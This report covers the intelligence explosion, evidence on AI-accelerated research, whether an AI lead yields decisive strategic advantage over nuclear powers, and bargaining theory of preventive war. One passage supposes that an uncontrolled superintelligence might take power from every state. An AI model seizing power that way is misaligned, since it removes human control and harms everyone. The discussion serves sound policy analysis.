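# The intelligence explosion and urgent bargaining between states

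## Intelligence explosion, superintelligence and the states competing to build it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence speeds up AI research so much that each advance brings the next one sooner. Some governments and researchers expect one within a few years, and they worry that the first state to control the result could dominate the rest. This belief affects international politics whether or not it is true. A government that thinks the contest will soon be over may speed up its own programme or try to disrupt a rival's. It may also negotiate now, while it still has something to offer.

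Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap between ASI and people could be as great as the one between people and fieldmice. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) There is no agreed test for AGI or ASI, and a few experts maintain that AGI has already arrived. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

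### How AI research feeds on itself

The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how an intelligence explosion could happen. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than every person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term broadly enough to cover cases where people still do almost all the research. In that sense it has already begun, since AI helps write the code for new AI systems. It is still unclear how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

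In rough outline, the loop starts when a company trains a model that can write code and run experiments, and its researchers hand over part of their work to it. The next model arrives sooner and can take on more, so the one after that arrives sooner still. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that every turn of the loop leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build its successor.

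Handing research over to AI matters because the number of AI workers can grow much faster than human research effort, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts at under 5% growth a year. The paper estimates that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year while the compute available for running models grew about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers could grow around 25-fold annually. This barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI's contribution rivals the human one, the total starts growing at the AI's rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years is likely. Their conclusion depends on the growth lasting, and they note that the largest training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power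 and other inputs.

The loop can run through three different things, and they differ a great deal in speed.

The software loop improves algorithms, training methods and scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and plan its work) without new hardware. Ord estimates that one turn of the loop takes seconds for a redesigned scaffold and months for a better version of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Because the work happens inside existing data centres, a foreign government would see very little from outside and would have to rely on spies, leaks or the sudden appearance of a much better model.

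In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips for existing factories to make. Each round has to wait for manufacturing, and the orders and shipments leave evidence in the supply chain.

The slowest loop is chip production, in which AI improves the factories and their machines and helps build more of both. Ord thinks a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the light-based printing process behind the most advanced chips, takes decades to design, though AI might shorten that. Anyone with satellite pictures can see factories and power stations being built, so the kind of explosion that would give other states the least warning would also be the hardest for them to see.

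### The evidence in late 2026

Much of the current argument relies on work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may finish them far faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

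Research also involves deciding what is worth doing, and the models did much worse at this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff scored the designs and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The finding that alarmed people most came two weeks earlier, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, let METR's researchers examine its internal data and interview its staff for 11 weeks. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026),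 METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, but was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

The doubling is a serious estimate by people who saw the data, but outsiders cannot yet check it and have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR warned that the index behind the estimate covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis the writer Ramez Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*,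 find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

It led one prominent group of forecasters to shorten their timelines. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tracks two milestones. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", exists roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. The second, "top-expert-dominating AI", beats leading human experts at virtually every task. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all judged that it would likely arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%.

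Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and their full model, once fitted to METR's finding, gave a median of February 2027. These results don't independently confirm METR's finding, because the METR report was the biggest single reason for the change. Their model had given a speed-up this large by November a less than 4% chance, which suggests that they didn't understand the process very well beforehand. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so it describes what happens if the bargaining this report covers fails or never takes place.

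Data from another developer are less alarming. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, tracks how often agents finish research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one.

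Naam thinks these figures undermine the famous charts altogether. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, agents at OpenAI manage tasks of about 16 minutes and agents at Google about nine. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how task length is defined, since METR uses the time generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. That difference could explain most of the gap between METR's 27 hours and OpenAI's two to four at 50% success, but it can't explain most of the gap at 80%. Current agents seem able to do long tasks some of the time but only short ones reliably, which is a problem for anyone planning to remove human oversight.

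*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration on three measures. These focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

### Will it explode, or fade?

Some of the doubts are theoretical and don't depend on the latest data. In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He argued that good ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, and that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part. Rendall and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, count his paper among the strongest against it.

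A simple model shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose the efficiency of AI researchers, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A* raised to the power *r*. If *r* is below 1, *A* grows more slowly than exponentially. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and *A* doubles at regular intervals. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *A* tends to infinity at a finite date.

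In the economic models that Ord examines, with AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of compute, *r* equals 1 + λ − β. Here λ is how much extra researchers help (at most 1, because they duplicate each other's work), and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. So *r* exceeds 1 only if λ is larger than β, and Thorstad's point about ideas is in effect a prediction that β is larger.

Ord's own objection to the infinite curve concerns the generation time, which is how long one turn of the loop takes. In a toy model from 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. The first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. This happens only if the turns keep shrinking towards zero. Real turns involve training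 runs, experiments and factories, and each probably has some minimum duration. Once the loop reaches that minimum, Ord thinks a plausible path is rapid but steady exponential growth, which eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit of hardware, algorithms or data.

Even without an explosion in the mathematical sense, a loop that made research ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year. Ord also shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule one out. METR's doubling and OpenAI's small increase therefore can't settle whether one is under way, and better data of the same kind may not either.

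Experts have long given the case for an intelligence explosion roughly even odds. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely it was that one argument was broadly correct: that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer was 41–60%, much as in 2016. More recently, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He is sympathetic to the AI Futures Project but still thinks some people are overreacting.

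But a government can act on the forecast without believing it. A 20% chance that a rival will have superintelligence within two years would be among the most important facts in its foreign policy.

### Who is competing

The competitors are mainly private firms in the United States and China, backed by their governments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models as of December 2026. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months.

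That gap could be wider or narrower than it looks. A comparison of public models leaves out internal ones, and when METR did its study, Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the public had seen, according to Rodriguez. But if a US company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, Lifland and colleagues expect that China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the model itself. It is also unclear how far the two countries share the same goal. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, even though many in Washington talk as if it were.

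If the leader's research ran ten times faster than before, a six-month lead, which would be modest in most industries, would amount to five years of progress at the old pace. Some writers think a lead of that size could become a decisive strategic advantage, one that no rival could ever overturn.

Diplomacy would not speed up to match AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening at ten times its actual pace, which shortens the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Treaties take years to negotiate, and the forecasts above leave one or two, so a government that believes them might expect the outcome to be settled before it could negotiate a treaty.

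## Would a lead in AI become lasting dominance?

A rival that reaches superintelligence first threatens other states only if its lead brings a decisive strategic advantage. A government could accept the most aggressive forecasts and still have little reason to fear that rival if it doubted the lead would bring that advantage. A state has a decisive strategic advantage if it can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely, according to a definition that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates.

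A state that could win any war but would lose several cities in the process probably doesn't meet this standard, because the threat to those cities would still restrain it. Delaney uses the term more loosely in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, where the holder is almost certain to get its way but might suffer heavy losses. He reserves "overwhelming strategic advantage" for a state that could get its way with negligible losses.

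### Four beliefs, multiplied

A government that fears losing its independence to a rival's AI relies on four beliefs. It expects AI to set off an intelligence explosion, and a small lead to grow during the explosion instead of vanishing as others copy or steal the technology. It also expects the lead to produce military or economic dominance, and the leader to use this dominance against other states.

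Suppose an analyst gives the explosion a 60% chance and each of the three later steps a 50% chance. The chance that all four happen is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%, even though no single step looked unlikely.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. An analyst who judges each step separately can badly underestimate the overall chance, because one fact may make several steps likelier at once. The most obvious such fact is the speed of the explosion. Suppose fast and slow explosions are equally likely. In a fast one, the lead has an 80% chance of growing and, if it grows, an 80% chance of producing dominance. In a slow one, both figures are 20%. Each step still averages 50%, but the chance of both happening is 34% instead of 25%, which raises the chance for the whole chain to about 10%.

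Even a 7.5% chance may be enough to frighten a government. In a simple model by Patell and Guest, a state would lose *V* if a rival exploited a decisive advantage, and *c* in a war that prevented this. If the chance of exploitation is *p*, waiting has an expected loss of *pV*, so war looks better once *p* exceeds *c/V*. (In their model *p* is the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive, but the arithmetic is the same for the whole chain.) A state that considers domination 20 times as bad as the war would fight at anything above 5%, while one that considers it only twice as bad would have a threshold of 50%.

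A nuclear war could destroy most of what the state wants to protect, so the higher threshold is more realistic for a full-scale attack, and 7.5% is far below it. Measures that put less at risk, such as sabotage, seem justified at lower probabilities.

### Keeping the lead

Faster research makes a six-month lead worth more, even if the follower stays only six months behind. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Delaney adds that the leader might use its better AI to hold back its rivals' programmes.

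A state's advantage over its rivals depends on how far ahead its AI is at any moment, because no level of AI capability makes the first state to reach it supreme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that many advocates of racing overlook this. A state with very advanced AI might easily dominate a country that has only today's models, yet have no decisive advantage over one whose models are slightly worse.

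Theft could keep the leader's advantage small. Aschenbrenner thought security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or the finished model, and start its own intelligence explosion. But his claim that a lead of months could be decisive holds only if the leader can keep its secrets. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts conclude that espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

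But a stolen model still needs chips to run on. Delaney suggests that China's shortage of compute could keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats it as an open question whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI compute would make scientific discoveries decisively faster. If so, a lasting lead is more likely to come from data centres than from secret algorithms, because data centres can't be stolen by copying files.

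### The case for dominance

Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in and about as numerous as the American-led coalition. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists and engineers could do decades of military research in that time.

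The leader might also outgrow everyone else. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that economies could grow by tens of per cent a year once robots can do physical work. After a decade of 30% annual growth, an economy would be about ten times the size of a rival that started out equal and grew at 3% a year. It could then build more drones and missile interceptors than the rival could match.

New weapons could matter sooner than growth. He lists hacking that shuts down an opponent's military, drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, and new biological weapons. He also expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, huge numbers of mouse-sized drones would sabotage the nuclear weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors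 for each missile that remained.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two outcomes that Aschenbrenner treats as one. One is a "strategic monopoly", in which a single state has the power to reshape world affairs. The other is "subnuclear dominance", meaning superiority at everything below the level of nuclear war, which a state could have without a strategic monopoly.

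Delaney is also fairly confident that dominance would follow. He has put the chance at more than 50% that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone built superintelligence. But he grants that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralize an enemy's nuclear weapons. An attack that jammed most of the launchers might still leave dozens of warheads ready to fire.

### Fearon's reply

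The most thorough reply is by James Fearon, a political scientist known for a 1995 theory of why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. It appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. Fearon, who uses "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence, doubts that AGI would let a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear power.

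Before nuclear weapons, Fearon argues, a state could generally destroy an enemy's cities only after defeating its army. A nuclear state can destroy those cities without winning a battle. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, and before 1945 it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now that it has nuclear weapons, no country can safely invade it. The United States has not been able to use its thousands of extra warheads, or its wealth, to make North Korea give up its weapons. Fearon therefore sees little reason to expect that an AI-driven boom would let a state conquer a nuclear rival.

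He compares the old conflicts between great powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and serious conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares affects the result at least as much as how strong it is.

A state could escape the auction only with a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either.

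A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of things would have to go right, and no one could rehearse the attack against the real target. If the attack required 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, it would succeed about 37% of the time. An attacker would add backups but could not be sure how well they would work. Fearon's deeper objection is that even a superintelligence could not give a trustworthy estimate of the odds, because it would have no realistic test data.

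A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how the odds of success affect whether a strike is worthwhile. Let π be the chance that the strike succeeds, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attack. The attacker breaks even when *V* equals (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Ignoring *I*, a strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense only if winning is worth at least a ninth of the damage from a nuclear counterattack. At 50%, winning must be worth at least as much as the damage. The same paper's model of the race to AGI leaves out this deterrent, because it assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely and need not fear retaliation. Fearon's chapter is an argument against that assumption.

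The defender can also make the attacker's job harder. It can put out decoys and move its forces at random, which no AI can predict by reasoning alone. It can isolate its command systems from outside networks and authenticate orders with printed tables of random codes. Even if a cyberattack disabled those systems, the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal.

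Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and the attacker can surround them with decoys. A state could also deliver nuclear bombs without missiles, by smuggling small devices into its enemy's cities in advance, perhaps along with illegal drugs, or by releasing underwater drones near major ports. Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

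Fearon draws partly on Edward Geist, who argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer could solve the problem of combining so much sensor data into a reliable picture of every target. That may be too strong. A problem can be intractable in its hardest cases and still have approximate answers that are good enough for an attacker. The lack of information is a better reason to doubt that a computer could find every target, since it can't locate a submarine if its sensors recorded nothing useful.

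Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reached a similar conclusion in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are getting noisier, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. According to a summary of the interview, a strike that destroyed 95% of Russia's or China's arsenal would still leave enough to do unacceptable damage. Patell and Guest report that Coates also considers a decisive advantage unlikely for technical reasons.

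### What the reply leaves open

Fearon makes a strong case that a state leading in AI could not safely march into Beijing or Moscow. His case is weaker if defence becomes too expensive or the attacker moves too quickly for the defender to adapt.

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been out of reach mainly because they cost too much. A defender loses the spending contest if it needs a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, but wins if AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival has no comparable AI. Pimpale believes that by the mid-2030s the state leading in AI could afford radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival that built more missiles would spend more on each one than the leader spent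 on countering it.

His figures don't quite support the tenfold cut in costs that he predicts. At two rocket companies he uses as examples, research, development and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper components and production. He argues correctly that these involve a lot of office work too, but he expects the full cut without progress in robotics. His plan also concentrates on missiles and the platforms that launch them, so it does little about a bomb already hidden in a city.

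Time is the more serious problem for Fearon's argument. He assumes that a threatened state will respond, but nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, whose construction started in 2020 and should end in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI that makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old pace, and the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on patrol.

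Some of Fearon's countermeasures are much quicker, though. Decoys, for example, don't take ten years to make. The attacker also faces delays, because it has to manufacture and launch satellites and interceptors. Other countries can watch the factories and launches. The defender would be in most danger if AI sped up the leader's factories as well as its research. Winter-Levy and Lalwani regard a very fast intelligence explosion as the main uncertainty in their argument, because it could give the leader an opportunity before rivals had adapted.

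There is a precedent for such a window. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. The United States never used this advantage to attempt a disarming strike. Finding the submarines was not enough, because a disarming strike would also have had to destroy all the Soviet Union's other nuclear weapons.

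Fearon accepts that a lead in AI could matter more below the nuclear level. Better targeting or cyberattacks could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent doesn't consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting could matter. If only one side had AI that could disable the other's military networks while protecting its own, its conventional forces could benefit greatly, at least for a while. He also expects AI to help small groups make weapons of mass destruction and to make propaganda more effective. He offers no defence against AI that could control people's minds, though he regards the idea as fanciful.

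His argument also doesn't show that the many countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would be safe. Even for a nuclear power, safety from invasion may not be enough. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party loses power entirely or if the country merely stops being a great power, and the second could happen without a war. North Korea is safe from conquest, yet no leader in Beijing would want China to have North Korea's place in the world. Economic growth could therefore produce an outcome that a rival dreads even if Fearon is right about all the military questions.

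### Would the leader use it?

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to conquer the world. Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute this restraint to political, ethical and normative constraints. The precedent is encouraging but limited, since early atomic bombs were few and a war against the Soviet Union would have brought terrible losses. A state with a truly decisive advantage would face less resistance.

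The United States might still decide that domination wasn't worth the trouble. Delaney notes that a confrontation with China could divert resources from America's explosive growth and sacrifice gains from trade. If some Chinese warheads survived, American cities would be at risk. But the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests, and China's leaders know this.

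They would also have to trust people who are not yet in office. Patell and Guest observe that a government can mean well now and become aggressive later, because its leaders change or because having so much power changes them. Even if the leading government was entirely benign, other states could lose their independence if it failed to control its superintelligence, because the AI itself might take power from everyone. A US promise of good behaviour would therefore not be enough to reassure China.

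### Acting on the belief

Governments will have to act before anyone knows which of these arguments is right. In the same volume as Fearon's chapter, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than its actual capabilities. Patell and Guest similarly argue that a state may attack because it fears that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, even if such an advantage is technically impossible. Fearon might persuade an American president that nuclear deterrence is safe, but Chinese and Russian leaders would have to believe it too.

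Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered. This is a personal judgement, and he gives reasons to doubt it. Influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and the Chinese establishment may find talk of decisive advantages too speculative to act on.

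Fear could change nuclear policy years before anyone has built the AI systems that states fear. Pimpale expects states that lose confidence in their deterrents to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching their missiles on warning of an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. The United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrents, according to Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

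Russia has reacted this way to a much weaker threat, American missile defences that could not have stopped a large Russian missile attack. Fearon thinks that Russia's worries about these defences, and about the US withdrawal from the treaty that limited them, probably contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defence can intercept.

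## Why a fast shift in power can defeat a deal both sides want

A government that fears a rival's AI can do more than attack or wait. It can also ask to be paid for staying calm. The rising state, the one whose relative power will probably grow, has good reason to pay, because an attack would hit it while it is still vulnerable. The declining state has good reason to accept if the payment beats its prospects in a war. (If the United States led an intelligence explosion, it would be the rising state in this sense and China the declining one, even though people usually call China the rising power.)

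Political scientists have a theory of war as failed bargaining that explains when such deals fail. It gives a rough idea of how worried a government must be before no believable offer can satisfy it.

### Why there is almost always a deal

The modern form of the theory comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995). In its main example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each state, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The range of acceptable deals is $40 wide, equal to the war's total cost to the two states.

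Unequal strength shifts this range in the stronger state's favor but doesn't eliminate it. If one state had a 90% chance of winning, fighting would be worth $70 to it and minus $10 to its opponent, so both would prefer any split that gave the stronger state more than $70 to a war. So the balance of power can't explain a war by itself, as the economists Baliga and Sjostrom also stress. There must also be a reason why the two sides didn't settle.

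Fearon found two reasons that he considered convincing: states keep secrets, and they can't bind themselves to keep promises.

### Secrets and bluffs

Suppose both states in the example are sure they would win. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing information about their armies, but each gains by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans, so neither can trust what the other says.

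Fearon gives the 1904 war between Russia and Japan as an example. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. He had better information, because Japanese intelligence had studied the Russian forces closely and Japan knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe it and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

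If a government loses nothing by giving a warning, it will give whichever warning gets it the best terms, so its rival can't learn anything from it. Mobilising an army is more convincing because a government that was bluffing might not dare to do it, but this also means that convincing signals tend to be dangerous.

AI could make these problems worse. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* points out that faster technological change probably gives states more secrets, and more valuable ones. A state with a hidden lead may be unable to demonstrate it, even on a small scale, without letting its rivals study it and respond. For example, using a cyberweapon once may show the victim which vulnerability to patch.

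More openness would help with all this, but it can't prevent every war. In the standard models of private information, a state that knows everything about its opponent always prefers to buy it off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thought this gave a strange account of 1939. Britain had been unsure what Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March, war became more likely as the British government grew increasingly confident that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

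### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides would choose over conflict fails because one of them will have reason to break it later. No court can force a great power to keep its promises, so other states can rely on them only as long as it has an incentive to keep them.

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Between states, this situation can lead to preemptive war, where a government attacks because it thinks it is about to be attacked. In a preventive war, the threat is further off. The political scientist Jack Levy describes the attacker as wanting a war soon to avoid the risk of one later under worse conditions.

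In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it expects no later war. He gives the example of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power over Americans. China could likewise fear an American superintelligence without expecting an American invasion.

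This kind of distrust can arise even when both governments understand each other perfectly and want to avoid a war, because both know that the rising state will be able to demand better terms later. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that private information and commitment problems both create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and that commitment problems matter more.

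Fearon considered a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided. In 1870, France and Prussia disagreed over who should become king of Spain, and only one person could hold the throne at a time. Superintelligence might seem indivisible too if only the first state to build it could ever control it.

But Powell showed that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem too. Suppose one state has a 40% chance of winning such a prize in a war and the other has 60%. Both would be better off drawing lots with the same odds, because they would avoid the cost of fighting. But the loser of the draw might fight for the prize anyway instead of handing it over. So even if two states could not share control of a superintelligence, they could fairly draw lots for it without war, but nothing would force the loser to accept the result.

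### When the best credible offer is too small

Powell's condition for when a deal fails follows from comparing what the declining state can get by fighting now with the most its rival can credibly offer.

Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 each year, forever. A benefit next year counts for δ times as much as the same benefit this year, so all the benefits together are worth 1/(1 − δ), which is 20 if δ is 0.95. If the states fight, the winner takes all the benefits from then on, less a share *d* that the war destroys. The rising state would win a war with probability *p* this year and *p'* next year.

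If the declining state attacks now, it can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ). The rising state must offer at least that much to prevent the attack.

The rising state can hand over all of this year's output, which is worth 1. It cannot credibly promise all of the output from later years, because from next year it could get *p'*(1 − *d*)/(1 − δ) by fighting, and nobody will believe that it would settle for less. The most it can credibly give up from those years is the remainder, which is worth δ[1 − *p'*(1 − *d*)]/(1 − δ) today.

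The deal fails if attacking is worth more than these two payments together. Multiplying everything by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

(1 − *d*)(δ*p'* + 1 − *p*) > 1

The second bracket adds the rising state's chance of winning next year (slightly discounted) to the declining state's chance of winning this year. If the balance of power is steady, the sum can't exceed 1 and there is always a deal, however unequal the two states are. If power shifts quickly, each state is strong at a different time, and what they could seize may add up to more than there is to share. War also destroys some of what they could seize, so a deal fails only if the sum exceeds 1 by enough to cover that loss.

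Suppose the rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war now. If it gains a decisive strategic advantage next year, its chance rises to 95%; otherwise, its chance stays at 40%. Fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake.

Attacking now gives the declining state a 60% chance of winning 16 years' output, which is worth 9.6 years' output. If its rival is certain to gain the advantage, the rival could expect to win 15.2 of the 20 years' output by fighting next year. A deal next year would then leave the declining state at most 4.8, which is worth 4.56 today. Adding this year's output brings the rival's best credible offer to 5.56, which is less than 9.6, so the declining state attacks.

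Yet both states would do better by splitting everything equally forever than by fighting now. Each would get 10 from the split, while a war now would be worth 9.6 to the declining state and 6.4 to the rising one. Next year, though, the rising state could expect 15.2 from fighting, so it would demand new terms.

If the declining state were certain that its rival would not gain the advantage, the best credible offer would be worth 13.92 to it, far more than a war. The best credible offer and a war are worth the same when the state thinks its rival is about 52% likely to gain the advantage. Above that threshold, no credible offer is good enough. If fighting destroyed only 5% of the total, the threshold would fall to about 14%. If fighting destroyed more than about a third, a credible offer could be good enough even if the state were certain that its rival would gain the advantage.

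These thresholds are generous to peace, because they assume that the declining state gets the best terms its rival could credibly offer. In Fearon's own model of preventive war, the rising state makes all the demands and leaves its opponent only just willing to accept them. If the rising state still gives up this year's whole output but bargains that hard from next year onwards, the thresholds are much lower:

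| Share that fighting destroys | Belief that defeats the deal, with the best credible terms | Belief that defeats the deal, with a hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 4% |
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 20% | 52% | 6% |
| 30% | 86% | 8% |
| 40% | none | 10% |

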